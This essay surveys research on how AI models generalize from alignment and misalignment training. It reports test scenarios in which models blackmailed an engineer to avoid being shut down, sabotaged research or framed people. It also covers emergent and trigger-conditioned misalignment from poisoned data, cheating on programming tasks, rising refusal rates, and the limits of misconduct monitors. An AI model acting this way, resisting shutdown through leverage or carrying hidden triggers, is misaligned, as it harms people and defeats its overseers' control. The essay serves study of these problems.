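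How widely a model will generalize from such examples is hard to predict. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its AI assistant, Claude, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Yet other researchers have changed models' conduct in many fields with examples from just one. These findings can both be true if generalization depends on what the examples contain and what the model learned before it saw them.

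### Ten thousand refusals

In 2025, Anthropic reported on tests that placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one test, some models blackmailed an engineer after learning, while handling a company's email, that he was about to shut them down and was having an affair.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in Claude's training. Nearly all the conversations that taught Claude 4 to avoid harm were ordinary chats in which it had no tools. When it faced a dilemma with access to an email account, the model seems to have relied on what it learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, from a huge collection of text that included science fiction about badly behaved AIs. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario called the AI by a name other than Claude.

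Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples like the test reduced its average misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The test covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. To make the training examples, the researchers had Claude generate scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined, a total of 30 million tokens (words or parts of words).

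The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. The assistant declined in these transcripts too, but it more often discussed its ethics and values. The best version cut misconduct to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every set and got similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference. A larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

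Two features of the plain refusals may explain why they had so little effect. Some of them ignored the unethical option, so they fit the rule "get on with the task" as well as any rule about ethics. They were also Claude's own answers with the bad ones filtered out. Since the model already declined in most of the dilemmas, training it on more of its own refusals may have taught it little.

### Three million tokens of advice

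Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations that looked nothing like the test. In these conversations, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to act on a larger part of the network without human approval. The assistant discusses the risks but declines to say how large that part should be, because it thinks the engineer's colleagues, the company's leaders and perhaps regulators should be involved in the decision.

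Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like transcripts, and the resulting model did better on a broader automated audit of misbehavior. Anthropic had used test-like data to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models trained without such data. A developer who trains on test-like data also can't rely on the test to detect this misbehavior.

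To make the advice, Claude invented scenarios based on sections of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. It drafted and revised the user's question, drafted an answer, and rewrote the answer to follow the relevant section more closely. When Claude didn't revise the questions, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's 1%. Misconduct was 19% when it didn't rewrite the answers, so the unusual questions helped very little on their own.

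In another experiment, the researchers took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user asks for something harmful, and varied the setting without changing the user's messages. They added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the request. When training included some of these altered tasks, the model's conduct in the dilemmas improved faster, by a small but significant margin. The added diversity is a plausible explanation, but the dilemmas also involve tools, so the altered tasks may have helped because they were more like the test.

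The table shows what changed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Result | Number of examples | Diversity of situations | Stated reasons and response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals or refusals with ethical reasoning | 15% or 3% misconduct | Similar | Similar | Both changed |
| About 29 or 85 million tokens of refusals with reasoning | 3% or 1% misconduct | Changed | Probably changed | Similar |
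| 85 million tokens of refusals or 3 million of advice | About 1% for both | Changed | Changed | Both changed |
| Advice with or without rewritten answers | 1% or 19% misconduct | Same | Same | Both changed |
| Harmful requests with or without added tools and instructions | Slightly faster improvement | Same requests | Changed | Not applicable |

None of these comparisons separates the effect of stated reasons from the effect of response quality. An answer that Claude has rewritten to fit its constitution probably explains more, but it may also be more careful or complete, or reach a better decision. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. A direct test of that conclusion would compare equally good answers with and without explanations.

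### Documents that give the examples a meaning

A developer can also supply the reasons before the model sees any examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on varied synthetic documents about its model spec, which describes how it should behave and why.

In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. Cream cheese is both cheaper and more American, so the examples fit a preference for either quality. Beforehand, the researchers had trained one copy on documents that attributed such preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for America. After both stages, the first copy preferred affordable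 art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Training on the documents alone, without the cheese conversations, had a weaker effect.

The examples were the same in number, diversity and quality, so the difference must come from the documents. The documents gave each model an inductive bias toward one of the rules that fit the examples, as if the family's robot had read about washing-up before seeing the twenty photographs.

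Li and colleagues then used documents about self-preservation that explain, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations. The test again involved an email agent that discovers it may be replaced.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
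| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach the same rate, depending on the model and on whether the examples included written reasoning. This comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. Qwen3-32B eventually did about as well without any documents when the researchers used up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning.

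One of their experiments comes close to isolating the effect of stated reasons. It compared three versions of a model spec that shared the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. The researchers gave the models the same amount of text for each version. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

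Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect with Anthropic's own documents. After they trained Claude on documents about its constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement in conduct lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### How much contradiction the documents survive

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in an invented world, where pretraining could offer little help. Each model chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who obey a charter, others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

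When the two motives favored different choices in the test, GLM-4.5-Air made the choice its documents described in about 90% of cases. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The model trained on charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite 190 million tokens of midtraining. The model trained on profit documents chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%.

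This is less strange than the proportions suggest, because after the change "maximize profit" fits all 8,192 examples, while "follow the charter" contradicts 164 of them (2%). A learner that treats every example as correct should therefore drop the charter. Some of the game-playing agents were much slower to drop a wrong goal, and kept it until about 10% of their levels contradicted it. Learning from so few examples is dangerous because, in real training data, the few examples that contradict a goal may be mistakes. Ordinary questions wouldn't reveal that the model had dropped the charter, because it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

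The documents were also a poor substitute for demonstrations. In a further experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. After training on documents about all seven, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly on the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. Gemma 3 27B improved less, from 26% to 37%. Some of the documents contained demonstrations of the two clauses, and the gains shrank when the researchers replaced those demonstrations with descriptions.

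The documents' effect also depended on the training method. In a version of Gemma 4, they raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned an ambiguous task from demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it learned the same task by trial and error without written reasoning. Models that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may use better methods than the published ones. The study's fictional clauses may also be harder to extend than advice about fear and self-preservation, topics that many novels in the pretraining data cover. But the study shows that describing a principle does not ensure that the model acts on it.

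### Rewarding good conduct in one subject

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded good conduct directly. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations about them in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. In an engineering example, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change.

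These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. Compared with a model trained for just as long on the usual data alone, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores on three evaluations were significantly worse.

The researchers then used only health conversations for the 5%. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. When they instead left out health and science, the model still gave better answers about health.

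So one subject was enough for broad gains. The other 11 may still have helped, but the researchers used different sets of evaluations for the two models, so we can't rank the models from these figures. One subject can also cover several kinds of situation. Conversations about health, for example, can involve a false citation, a dangerous withdrawal from medication or a patient who demands certainty.

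To test whether the conversations alone explained the improvement, the researchers kept all of them but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. The model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had improved results on seven. Diverse situations didn't help significantly here without a reward for the right conduct in them, much as Claude's unusual questions had helped little without good answers.

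Part of the gain could come from refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But on requests that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, which makes it less likely that it had only learned to recognize tests. The average gain on those evaluations was smaller, at 3.6 points.

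Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations may be more similar to the training examples than they look. Honest reporting of a medical study and honest reporting of a programming result may depend on the same tendency in the model. If so, examples from medicine can strengthen that tendency everywhere, which the researchers hope is happening.

### Bad advice about cars

Models can generalize from bad conduct in the same way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security holes, and the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result after fine-tuning on 6,000 wrong answers in any one of eight fields, from health and law to car maintenance and mathematics. Correct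 answers did not have this effect. A model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries so little information that it could hardly create a villainous character from nothing, so Wang and colleagues looked for one the model had already learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, and found a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models.

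The researchers' explanation is that a nasty or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice strengthens that character, including the rest of its behavior. Strengthening a character the model already has is a small change, and it accounts for all 6,000 wrong answers. Networks trained from scratch had no such characters to draw on, and they needed hundreds of different replacement rules before they could apply a new one.

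Misconduct spreads more to questions that resemble the bad training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close 822 new questions were to that data in the original model's internal activity. They found an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a question's distance from the data and how evil the answers became after fine-tuning. Changing only the format of the examples, by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code or insecure code as advice, cut misconduct by an average of 52.5%. A model that had only been told to play an evil character showed no such dependence on distance, so the researchers reject the idea that fine-tuning replaces the model's whole personality. Fine-tuned models seem to generalize by something like the similarity formula of the exemplar models, although features from pretraining could still determine which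 questions count as similar.

Many models hardly show the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three more did so with one. The misconduct also appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task after about 1,000 examples, with no detectable misconduct outside that task. It became misaligned over the remaining 4,000 or so examples.

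More examples of a narrow kind therefore led to wider generalization, the opposite of what the size principle predicts. However, the number of examples and the amount of training rose together, so either could be the cause.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, but the results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggest caution. In most of their runs, misconduct grew steadily as the error on the bad examples fell, and changing how the learning rate varied during training didn't produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. Both findings may be true, since a model can write insecure code reliably long before its error stops falling. "No detectable misconduct" means only that the difference from a model trained on secure code was too small to be statistically significant.

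### Whether a familiar concept is enough

The health conversations and the car advice both suggest that if a model has already learned in pretraining what an honest professional or a bad adviser is like, a few thousand examples from one field can be enough to make it adopt that character. The invented charter shows that examples may not be enough without such knowledge, since the models had not learned in pretraining what its two missing clauses required.

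But a model doesn't always learn the intended concept from examples, even when the concept is familiar. Llama had surely learned something about both affordability and America, but the cheese conversations fit either one. Claude had been trained on a lot of writing about ethics, and 10,000 refusals barely changed it. Examples have to make the intended concept a better explanation than its rivals, including ones as plain as "do as before". Six thousand wrong answers about cars may do this unusually well, since little else would explain why an assistant trained to help gave them.

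This would also explain why diversity matters more in some experiments than in others. Adding subjects helps little when the intended concept is already the easiest explanation of the examples. But if a surface feature explains them just as well, the developer has to vary that feature.

### Good examples that hide the bad ones

Real training data usually contains a few bad examples among many good ones, and the good ones seem to help prevent misconduct. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misconduct appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or once three quarters of the code was insecure. In a model already misaligned by insecure code, training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misconduct to 0.1%.

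In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such repairs can be superficial. They trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip.

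Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations gave a similar result. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When it was asked to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations didn't remove the problem either.

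The good examples had ruled out "always behave badly", but not "behave badly when there is fish" or "behave badly when there is code". To rule those out too, a developer would need to add safe fish recipes and secure code, not more harmless chicken recipes. The same kind of missing combination misled the networks trained on blond women but no blond men.

It may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw misconduct on ordinary questions when much less of the data was bad. Their good and bad answers shared a subject and format, so the model had no obvious cue to tell them apart. Bad conduct then spread everywhere unless there were enough good answers to keep it below what the tests could detect. Where a cue did separate good answers from bad, the model could keep both kinds of conduct.

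Some developers use another remedy, inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior acceptable, such as "cheating is allowed in this task", so that the model is less likely to learn to cheat in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that this too can leave a trigger, because misconduct returned when a prompt contained the instruction, and sometimes when it contained a harmless sentence of similar form or even one with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with written reasoning, generally reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

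A developer who doesn't know that the data contains poisoned fish has no reason to ask about fishing trips. Early stopping may not help, since Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts. Many developers therefore also run a separate classifier to detect misconduct. However, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that more diverse training data helps such classifiers recognize only some kinds of unfamiliar failure.
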